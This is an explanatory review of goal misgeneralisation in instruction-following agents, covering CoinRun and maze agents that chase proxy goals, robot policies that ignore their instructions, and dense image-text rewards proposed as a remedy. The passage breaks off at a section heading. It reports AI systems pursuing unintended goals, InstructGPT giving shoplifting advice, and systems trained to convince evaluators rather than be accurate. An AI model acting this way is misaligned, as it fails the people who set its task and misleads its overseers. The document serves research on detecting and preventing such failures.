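# Goal misgeneralisation in instruction-following agents and dense reward signals as a remedy

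## Instruction-following agents and the rewards used to train them

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training signal was correct. It is easiest to spot in instruction-following agents, whose actions should depend on a text instruction as well as on what they observe, because the intended goal is written down.

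The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, trained an agent on recordings of expert play in which the coin always lay at the far right, with the instruction "The goal is to collect the coin." When they then put the coin in random places, the agent often failed to collect it. They explain that the recordings fitted "go to the end of the level" just as well as "collect the coin". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already found this behaviour in agents that received no text, only the pixels of the game and a reward for the coin. When the coin was moved, those agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.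 Stating the goal in text evidently does not ensure that the agent learns that goal.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues proposed scoring each new image against the instruction and letting the agent act on the score. This reward, given at every step and recomputed from what the agent currently sees, can help keep the agent on the instructed task only if four conditions hold. The agent can ignore a fixed instruction (otherwise there is nothing to repair); the score adds information the agent lacked; the score stays right in settings where nobody has checked it; and the agent acts on it. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and a success rate alone does not show which one failed.

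### Observations, actions and returns

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as the current image of the game, and chooses an action, such as a jump. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action based on the observation and, if the policy takes instructions as input, the instruction. An episode is one run from start to finish. In CoinRun it ends when the agent reaches the coin, dies or runs out of time.

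An agent's observation can leave out information it needs to choose an action. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could occur in many places, each requiring a different action. A score computed from the current image has the same limit, so it cannot reflect a coin that is outside the frame.

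The reward is a number attached to each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Suppose an episode has three steps with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. It is easiest to work backwards:

- return from the third step: 0.9
- return from the second step: 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4
- return from the first step: 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6

Many methods also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return at step t is G(t) = r(t) + γ·G(t+1). With γ = 0.9, the three returns become 0.9, 1.31 and about 1.38. Discounting favours finishing early. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Kim and colleagues set γ to 1, so their returns are plain sums like the ones in the list.

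### Copying an expert and learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions and an algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the expected return. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents this way, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The policy improved over many attempts.

Imitation learning uses examples instead of a reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the expert. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the data pair each situation with the action the expert took, and the policy learns to predict the action from the situation. If the expert turned right at a crossroads, "turn right" is the correct answer, and the policy's error is its distance from that answer. The data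 don't record why the expert turned right. The aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, and generally not to outdo it.

The best-known test of the remedy, by Kim and colleagues, uses imitation. Their experts learned through reinforcement learning, training on 500 levels for 200 million steps per game. The researchers then recorded 500 episodes of expert play in CoinRun and 1,000 in the maze games, and trained the instruction-following agents to copy them. The per-step score is an extra input to a policy that learned by copying, so the results do not show what happens when a dense reward drives reinforcement learning.

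### How an image and a sentence become comparable

A neural network takes numbers as input, so an encoder first turns the instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) describe the common design in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*. The policy chooses its action from embeddings of both the instruction and the observation. Encoders trained on large bodies of text give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. In the survey's example, the embedding of "scorpion" is close to that of "spider" because both words appear near words like "venomous". This gives the policy some chance of handling a word that was absent from its own training.

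However, the embedding of an instruction does not change during an episode. "The goal is to collect the coin" has the same embedding whether the coin is one step away, fifty steps away, or already behind the agent. Kim and colleagues identify this as the weakness of policies that take the text directly as input.

Their alternative depends on encoders that place images and text in a shared space. The usual choice is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, each followed by a linear projection into the shared space. For each batch of N image-text pairs, the training algorithm compares every image with every text, raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false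 ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives a little over a billion false pairs per batch. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same procedure as a set of classification tasks in which the model must match each image to its text in the batch, and each text to its image.

CLIP measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It scales all embeddings to length one, so the cosine equals the dot product. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding (real ones have hundreds), the instruction is (0.6, 0.8), an image with a coin close by is (0.8, 0.6), and an image of an empty corridor is (1, 0). The image with the coin scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the corridor scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The score rises as the coin comes into view,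 which is what anyone using it as a reward hopes for.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP to tell which text belongs to which image, which does not guarantee that its score tracks progress towards a goal. Kim and colleagues warn that game and robot images can differ enough from CLIP's training images to make the score misleading, so they retrained part of the system on their own recordings.

### Sparse, dense and adaptive rewards

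A sparse reward is one the agent receives rarely, or only when it completes the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey, gives a typical scheme: +1 for success, −1 for failure, and 0 for every other step. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions between states that give more than the base reward. If one transition in 200 does, the density is 0.005. The paper also argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is, so a denser reward does not necessarily make a task easier.

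A dense reward, given at every step or nearly every step, is still clearly attractive. Under the CoinRun reward, a three-step episode that ends at the coin has rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and its undiscounted return is 10 from every step, so these numbers do not distinguish a useful jump from a pointless one. Some tasks have a built-in dense reward. For example, a walking robot can receive a reward at each step based on the gap between its actual speed and the speed its operator requested. For other tasks, the designer has to add a dense reward, such as one based on the distance between a robot and its navigation target.

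Developers of language-model agents have run into the same difficulty. *T1* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, reports that a reward for fully solved tasks gave zero to every unsuccessful attempt, including those that met some of the requirements. Complete successes were too rare to learn from. The developers instead rewarded the number of verification checks that an attempt passed. *T1* calls this reward dense, though in a different sense. It distinguishes degrees of completion, but it could still arrive just once, at the end of an attempt.

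An adaptive reward is a per-step reward that is recomputed from the current observation and the instruction, and that remains available after training. One example is the instruction score, which is the similarity between the current image and the instruction. Many dense rewards are not adaptive. A designer could reward a CoinRun agent for every step to the right, but this reward, though as dense as possible, would ignore both the instruction and the coin's position. A reward based on the true distance to the coin would be correct wherever the coin was, but the designer would have to supply that distance, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible outside one. The instruction score avoids this problem because it can be computed from just an image and a sentence.

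### Where a reward can act

A reward usually changes the policy's parameters during training and has no role afterwards. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments observed only pixels, so when the researchers moved the coin after training, the game still gave a reward of 10 for reaching it, but this reward had no effect on what the agents did. However dense such a reward is, it can improve the policy only during training and cannot correct the agent later.

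A reward can also be an input to a policy that has finished training. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built a policy that receives a target return along with its recent observations and actions. During training, the target is the return that the recorded episode went on to earn, so the network learns which actions accompanied high and low returns. After training, the user sets a high target return, and the system subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. In the three-step episode from earlier, the target starts at 1.6, falls to 1.4 after the first reward and to 0.9 after the second. The policy's behaviour can change with this input even though its parameters stay fixed. Kim and colleagues used this kind of return-conditioned policy, with instruction scores as the rewards.

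In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the return input seems to have helped mainly by separating good behaviour from bad. They compared their return-conditioned policy with plain behaviour cloning on three simulated walking and running tasks, with scores scaled so that 100 is expert level. When the recordings came from an agent's whole training history, good and bad episodes together, the return-conditioned policy averaged about 62 and cloning about 23. When the recordings all came from one middling policy, both averaged about 61. Kim and colleagues recorded only expert play, where there is much less to separate, so any benefit in their case would have to come from something else, presumably what the score indicates about the scene.

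Finally, a reward can drive further training in the new setting. That setting may not supply a reward, because nothing there detects whether the agent has reached the coin. Luketina and colleagues review systems that derive a reward from the instruction. These systems train the policy with a reward model, a learned function that predicts how well a state or course of action satisfies an instruction. In one design, the reward model learns to distinguish states that satisfy the instruction from states that the policy visits, and the agent is rewarded for reaching states that the model mistakes for satisfying ones. Using such a model after deployment requires new trials in the new setting, and the policy will learn whatever behaviour the model scores highly, even if the model is wrong.

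### What makes an instruction unseen

Luketina and colleagues say an effective instruction-following agent should, among other things, be able to handle unseen instructions, but an instruction can be new in quite different ways.

An instruction given at test time may contain new words. Kim and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin and then told it, "The goal is to collect the blue gem." In a maze game, they trained an agent with the instruction to collect "the line" and tested it with "the red diagonal line". The added words were new to the policy but almost certainly not to the text encoder, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Success on such a test therefore depends as much on the encoder as on the agent.

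An instruction may also combine familiar words in a new way. An agent that has learned "visit the ball", "visit the box" and "pick up the ball" has seen every part of "pick up the box". One system that Luketina and colleagues describe forces its embeddings to preserve such analogies, so adding the difference between "visit the box" and "visit the ball" to "pick up the ball" should give something close to "pick up the box".

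A familiar instruction can also appear in a new pairing with a scene, as when the coin is moved. The agent trained with that exact sentence, but never in a level where obeying it meant stopping short of the far wall. This is the cleanest kind of test for goal misgeneralisation. An agent that misses a blue gem may have no usable link between the word "gem" and the object, but that cannot explain why an agent runs past a coin it has collected hundreds of times in training.

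## What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin has failed its task, but it has not necessarily pursued the wrong goal. It may have navigated badly, its reward may have been wrong, or its instruction may have allowed what it did. Researchers mostly use two definitions to separate these cases. Both classify the CoinRun failure the same way, but they can classify an agent's behaviour differently when it is given a new instruction.

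### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent trained on a reward R and then placed in an environment that differs from training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward there because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem for any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. In a new setting, the model must have the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal but behave inconsistently with that goal and consistently with another. A model is capable of a task if it can learn to do it well quickly compared with learning from scratch, for example through a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does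 the corresponding task well without any tuning. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or want anything.

Under either definition, the training signal has to have been correct, as it was in CoinRun.

The definitions differ on the capability condition. An agent that can recognise a coin only when it lies against the far wall might therefore run skilfully to the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralisation, since the agent acts capably but gets little reward. Shah and colleagues would call it that only if a little retraining would get the agent to the coin, and otherwise would call it a capability failure. The same question arises for an agent that misses the blue gem, and watching it run to the wall is not enough to answer it.

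### How correct feedback leaves the goal open

In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, two opposite goals can fit the same correct data. An assistant learns from Alice's past choices how to book flights for her. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of price, number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 if so, 0 if not). Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. She once chose a non-stop night flight priced at 7, and turned down a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights give these flights −10, −12 and −13, so the one she chose scores highest.

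The weights 1, −5 and 2 give the same flights scores of 9, 1 and 3. They predict the same choice and also fit Alice's other recorded booking, although they describe a customer who enjoys paying more and flying at night. Now suppose the options are a non-stop day flight at 5 and a non-stop night flight at 9 (these prices are invented). Alice's weights give −5 and −12, while the other weights give 5 and 11. An assistant that has learned the other weights books the night flight. It has maximised its score without error, and all its training data were accurate.

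*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this more formally. Two goals are ambiguous over a set of training settings if, in each setting, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. If the goals diverge enough in some other setting, some agent that is capable in all settings and optimal throughout training will pursue the wrong goal there. The proof shows that such an agent exists, but not how often training would produce it.

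In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to single levels of a game. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than a chosen amount short of the best possible return on the true goal. A CoinRun level with the coin against the far wall is non-distinguishing, because the best way to reach the wall also collects the coin. Training on such levels never penalises an agent for pursuing the wall as well as possible.

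Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralisation: a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but diverges from it later, and training varied enough to produce robust skills. Without that variety, agents tend to memorise sequences of moves, which fail in a new level. Even when both prerequisites are met, an agent may still learn the intended goal.

### Testing whether behaviour is goal-directed

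"Appears to optimize" is a loose phrase, so Langosco and colleagues also give a formal version. It compares two explanations of a recorded path, or trajectory, τ. On one, the path came from an agent pursuing some reward function R. On the other, it came from a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to observations with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over many candidates:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R
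- p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the probability of each candidate before the path is observed. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its paths.

They tried this on a 20 × 20 grid, where the possible goals were the accessible squares. A device's action depended only on the type of cell in front of it, such as a wall or an empty cell. They made four kinds of path by hand and calculated how well each explanation fitted. The middle columns of the table show negative logarithms, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

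| Path | Fit as agent | Fit as device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old location | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders at random unless it meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new location | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The wandering path looks more like a device's behaviour than an agent's, so it counts as a capability failure. The path to the old location looks just as goal-directed as the path to the new one, and only its low reward shows that it is goal misgeneralisation.

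These paths were made to be clear-cut, so the result shows only that the method can sort easy cases. Langosco and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for goals and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For their video-game agents, they instead proposed a plausible proxy goal and checked whether the behaviour matched it.

### What the game-playing agents pursued

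The video-game agents each trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues classed it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level.

An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. One study calculated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Its agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline implied, so the coin seems to have had a little influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible. These agents probably collected most of their coins by accident.

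"Go to the end of the level" could mean several things, such as moving right or reaching the tall wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues separated these possibilities by looking at the two parts of their agent, the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the expected return from the current image, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actor.

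Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. An actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The critic had learned to use being at the wall as a proxy, while the actor had learned to move right. A system can therefore estimate how well things are going at every step and still act in ways that lower that estimate.

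Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes. In one experiment, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent still went to that corner when they placed the cheese elsewhere. In another, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so no location could serve as a proxy. They then gave the trained agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it could reach the gem only through the red line).

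The agent may not have simply learned "go to the yellow thing". In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, and they found that in the original maze this made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove that difference, and most of their agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, however, many agents chose it over the yellow gem.

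The explanation seems to be that images encode yellow as red and green at full strength, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel went for the green line, while those relying on red went for the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice of channel. A researcher who correctly concludes that an agent has a proxy goal may still misidentify the proxy.

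In the Keys and Chests game, the agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and receives a reward only for opening a chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test levels, keys outnumbered chests two to one. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen. The reward was sparse, and Langosco and colleagues suspect that the agent learned this proxy partly because it collected keys more often than it opened chests.

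### Wrong goal, wrong reward or unclear instruction

A wrongly specified reward can produce behaviour much like goal misgeneralisation. The easiest way to tell them apart is to score the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. It scores highly if the reward was wrong and poorly if the goal misgeneralised. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets 0, so the reward was sound. If the designer had rewarded every step to the right, the same run would have scored very well, and the designer's choice of reward would have been at fault.

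The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same division. Its example of "goal misspecification" is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators, without making their answers more accurate. Its example of goal misgeneralisation is the agent that ignores the coin after it has been moved. The two problems need different remedies, because correcting a reward does not help if it was already correct.

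An ambiguous instruction is a different problem. The yellow-line agent received no text, so it had no indication whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call its behaviour goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant it to collect lines. If the instruction were "collect the line", going to the gem would be an error. But if it were "collect the yellow line", neither the red line nor the yellow gem would satisfy it, so the agent's choice between them would not show that it had the wrong goal.

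A clear instruction does not rule out goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. Gopher was supposed to ask the user for any unknown values and then give the answer. The prompt included ten examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but for "6 + 2" it asked, "What's 6?" before answering 8. The prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known, so the instruction covered this case. Gopher behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering, which also fitted all ten examples.

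### Cases on the boundary

Agents can also complete part of a task. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters on contact, so the best strategy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once they are gone. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then played for 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. It still collected some apples, but fewer than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

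Shah and colleagues place this agent in the middle of a spectrum from wanting shields only when they are useful to always wanting them. This seems right, but it makes goal misgeneralisation a matter of degree. Langosco and colleagues require "low" reward without saying how low, and the definition from Abdel Sadek and colleagues includes a number, C, that somebody has to choose.

A robot told to put a ball in a box might pick up the ball and stop. It may have learned the goal of holding the ball, or it may be unable to let go over the box. Shah and colleagues choose examples in which the model does some non-trivial task almost perfectly, so a robot that reliably picks up the ball and holds it is a candidate for goal misgeneralisation. Their definition also requires that the robot be capable of putting the ball in the box, which it shows if it succeeds after a little tuning. If it can't do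 the task, stopping halfway is a capability failure, even if the behaviour looked purposeful.

An agent that pursues the wrong goal sometimes corrects its behaviour through further learning. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, and it cut down almost every tree. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave enough trees standing. Shah and colleagues still count the earlier phase as goal misgeneralisation, treating all experience up to that point as the training data. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and later learning could not help.

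The most difficult case is InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning included few harmful questions. If so, the goal of giving informative answers would have fitted the training data just as well as the intended goal, and the advice would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

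However, the people rating the answers had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. They might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, in which case the training signal was wrong and the model learned the behaviour it was rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues therefore leave open whether this is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

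To settle it, one would need to know how the raters would have scored a polite refusal to this question, and they may have disagreed. If so, it isn't clear that there was a single correct signal for the model to misgeneralise from. CoinRun avoids this problem because its reward is a simple rule that anyone can check. When the reward comes from people's ratings, or from a model trained on them, people can dispute whether the first condition for goal misgeneralisation is met.

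### Which proxy an agent acquires

None of these definitions predicts which goal an agent will learn when several fit. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that depend on simpler features or that give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the question systematically in small mazes.

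The researchers trained agents from pixels to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible targets, and one agent trained on each. Copies of each agent then trained on a second target, one for each of eight red or black objects, which brought the total in the main analysis to 108 agents. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes absent from training. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first.

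Brown and Young tested whether agents choose consistently when neither object is their target. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs identified the preferred object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. This figure averages over a larger group of about 300 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze, and leaves out pairs where the agent's choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. Even so, a single ranking describes most of these choices well. The agents had something like stable preferences, though training had not rewarded them for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects.

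Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, though this varied with the object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least influential.

Brown and Young also fitted a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training. Each feature has a strength, each pair of features has a similarity, and training on one object raises the value of others in proportion to their overall similarity to it. Working through their fitted numbers for an agent trained on a red cross, a blue cross gains about 63% as much value as the red cross itself, and a red ring about 25%. (This assumes that all values start at zero and that training runs until they settle.)

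Goals from early training persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. But the order of the stages seems to matter less than their content. A version of the model without information about the order predicted preferences almost as well as the full model, while a version without the first stage did much worse.

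Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from "shape over colour". Brown and Young used one learning algorithm, one random seed per agent and one type of network, to which they attribute the preference for shape. Most of their tests also had no right answer. An agent trained on a red cross is not wrong to choose a blue cross over a red ring, so the experiment shows more about how goals generalise than about how often they go wrong.

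More importantly for instruction-following agents, the mazes involved no text, so the results cannot show whether the words "collect the red ring" would override a preference for crosses, or whether a text encoder trained on millions of captions would change which features matter. The persistence of early goals suggests a risk for agents that learn a narrow task first and receive varied instructions later, but confirming this would require experiments with instructions.

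### Reading a drop in success

A drop in success rate does not by itself show that an agent pursued a wrong goal. Suppose two CoinRun agents each collect the coin in 95 of 100 training levels and in 50 of 100 levels where the coin has been moved. The first agent reaches the far wall in 45 of its 50 failures. The second falls into a pit or gets stuck in 45 of its 50 failures. Their success rates are equal, but only the first agent shows evidence of pursuing a proxy goal.

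The evidence must cover both where the agent went and what else it could do. New levels with the coin still at the far wall test whether the agent has kept its skills, because both goals require the same behaviour there. Levels with the coin elsewhere show whether it does well at the proxy while doing badly at the intended goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence and preference separately in this way. Their trained agents reached an object in 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so a preference for the wrong object was unlikely to reflect confusion.

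Successes need the same scrutiny, because an agent can reach the intended goal by accident while pursuing another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to a visible one. An agent heading for the wall could have collected some of the 50 coins in the example in the same way.

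## Why an agent can ignore its instruction

Kim and colleagues gave their CoinRun agent the same instruction, "The goal is to collect the coin", in every training episode. A constant input can't help predict something that varies, so the agent could have ignored the instruction without making more errors in training. The same is true of InstructRL, the text-conditioned baseline in their experiments.

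Training on many different instructions does not necessarily solve the problem, because an instruction adds no information if the policy could have guessed it from the scene. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that are built on a pretrained vision-language model and turn images and an instruction into actions. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people usually collect robot data by repeating one task many times in one scene, so if a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet".

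### When the scene gives the instruction away

Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the expert's action, and let π(a | v, ℓ) be the probability the policy gives that action. Behaviour cloning raises this probability across the recordings. Suppose the scene determines the instruction throughout training, so that ℓ = f(v) for some rule f.

1. Take any policy π that reads the instruction.
2. Build a second policy, π′(a | v) = π(a | v, f(v)), which infers the instruction from the scene and never reads the text.
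3. On every training example, the two policies give the expert's action the same probability, so their training errors are equal.

The data therefore give no reason to prefer the policy that reads the instruction over the one that ignores it. The two policies can differ only when a scene is paired with an instruction other than f(v).

Real data are rarely this tidy, and Lian and colleagues give a more general bound:

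I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known, and I(ℓ; a | v) is the information the instruction and the action give about each other beyond what the scene already gives. If two instructions are equally common in a scene, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. If one of them accounts for 99% of the scene's recordings, the uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, and the instruction can contribute no more than that to predicting the action. A policy that ignores the text then predicts actions only slightly worse than one that uses it.

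In an invented example, a robot works at two tables, one wooden and one white, each with a cup on the left and a bowl on the right. Every training recording at the wooden table has the instruction "pick up the cup", and every one at the white table has "pick up the bowl". At least three policies fit these recordings perfectly. The first goes left at the wooden table and right at the white one. The second goes left when it reads "cup" and right when it reads "bowl". The third finds the named object and goes to it. If someone swaps the instructions, the first policy goes to the wrong object at both tables, while the other two still go to the right one.

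| Situation | Correct | Follows the table | Follows the word | Finds the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: wooden table, "cup" | left | left | left | left |
| Training: white table, "bowl" | right | right | right | right |
| Instructions swapped: wooden table, "bowl" | right | left | right | right |
| Instructions swapped: white table, "cup" | left | right | left | left |
| Objects swapped: wooden table, "cup" | right | left | left | right |

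Swapping the instructions exposes a policy that acts only on the objects on the table and ignores the instruction. Another policy exploits the same kind of redundancy by using the instruction and ignoring where the objects are. If the cup is always on the left, this policy can move left whenever the instruction contains "cup", without locating the cup. It passes the swap test and fails only when someone moves the objects.

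The derivation proves that these policies fit the data, but not that training produces them. That takes experiments.

### Policies that follow the scene

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on images alone and compared it with the same model trained with instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the vision-only model succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the model with language in 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, a gap this small could be due to chance. The difference was large on some tasks, though. The vision-only model did slightly better at putting objects into cabinets, drawers and microwaves and closing them (54.0% against 50.3%), but much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%).

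This experiment shows that the text was almost unnecessary, but not that a VLA trained with text ignores it. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *When Vision Overrides Language*, where they trained VLAs with instructions and removed the instructions at test time. Both groups used LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four suites of tasks. The table shows success rates for Lian and colleagues' model and for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the VLAs that Fang and colleagues tested.

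| LIBERO suite | Lian: trained with text | Lian: trained without text | OpenVLA-OFT: with text | OpenVLA-OFT: text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 97.6% | 83.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% | 85.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 97.9% | 10.0% |

In the first three suites, each scene has one task. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that always attempted the same task would succeed about 10% of the time. Both models succeeded at roughly that rate, as the derivation predicts.

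Removing the instruction text lowered success more in other VLAs. Average success fell from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its predecessor, π0. The larger drop for π0 may mean that it relies more on instructions, but an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input and may have disrupted the model.

Changing the instruction is a better test than deleting it. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps the LIBERO scenes but changes the instruction to a different task that the robot could do there. It has 50 tasks, with 50 trials each. Some tasks involve objects that were only in the background during training, and others involve entirely new objects. For each trial, the researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the instructed object and whether the robot completed the instructed task. They recorded the same two things for the scene's original training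 task.

OpenVLA-OFT touched the instructed object in 4.7% of trials and completed the instructed task in 0.4%. In 78.6%, it completed the original task instead. For π0.5, these figures were 30.8%, 13.2% and 60.9%. When the researchers removed the original task's object from 15 of the scenes, average success on the new instructions across three VLAs rose from 20% to 40%. The object had evidently been drawing the arm away from the target.

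Habits formed in training can also override the sequence of steps in an instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated task in which three VLAs learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When asked to pack fries and then a drink, they succeeded in 0% to 15% of trials and tended to reach for the burger, which had come first in every recording. In one of Fang and colleagues' real-robot experiments, π0.5 learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple on the tray, it often added the banana too.

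VLAs do not always ignore text. Lian and colleagues also trained models on two large collections of real-robot recordings with much more varied scenes. The vision-only model's training error was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model with language, and they take this as a sign that visual shortcuts exist even in diverse data. But in tests in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings, the vision-only model had a success rate near 0%, compared with 55.2% for the model with language. If the model with language had learned to ignore its instructions, it should have done about as badly as the vision-only model.

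### Words that trigger a movement

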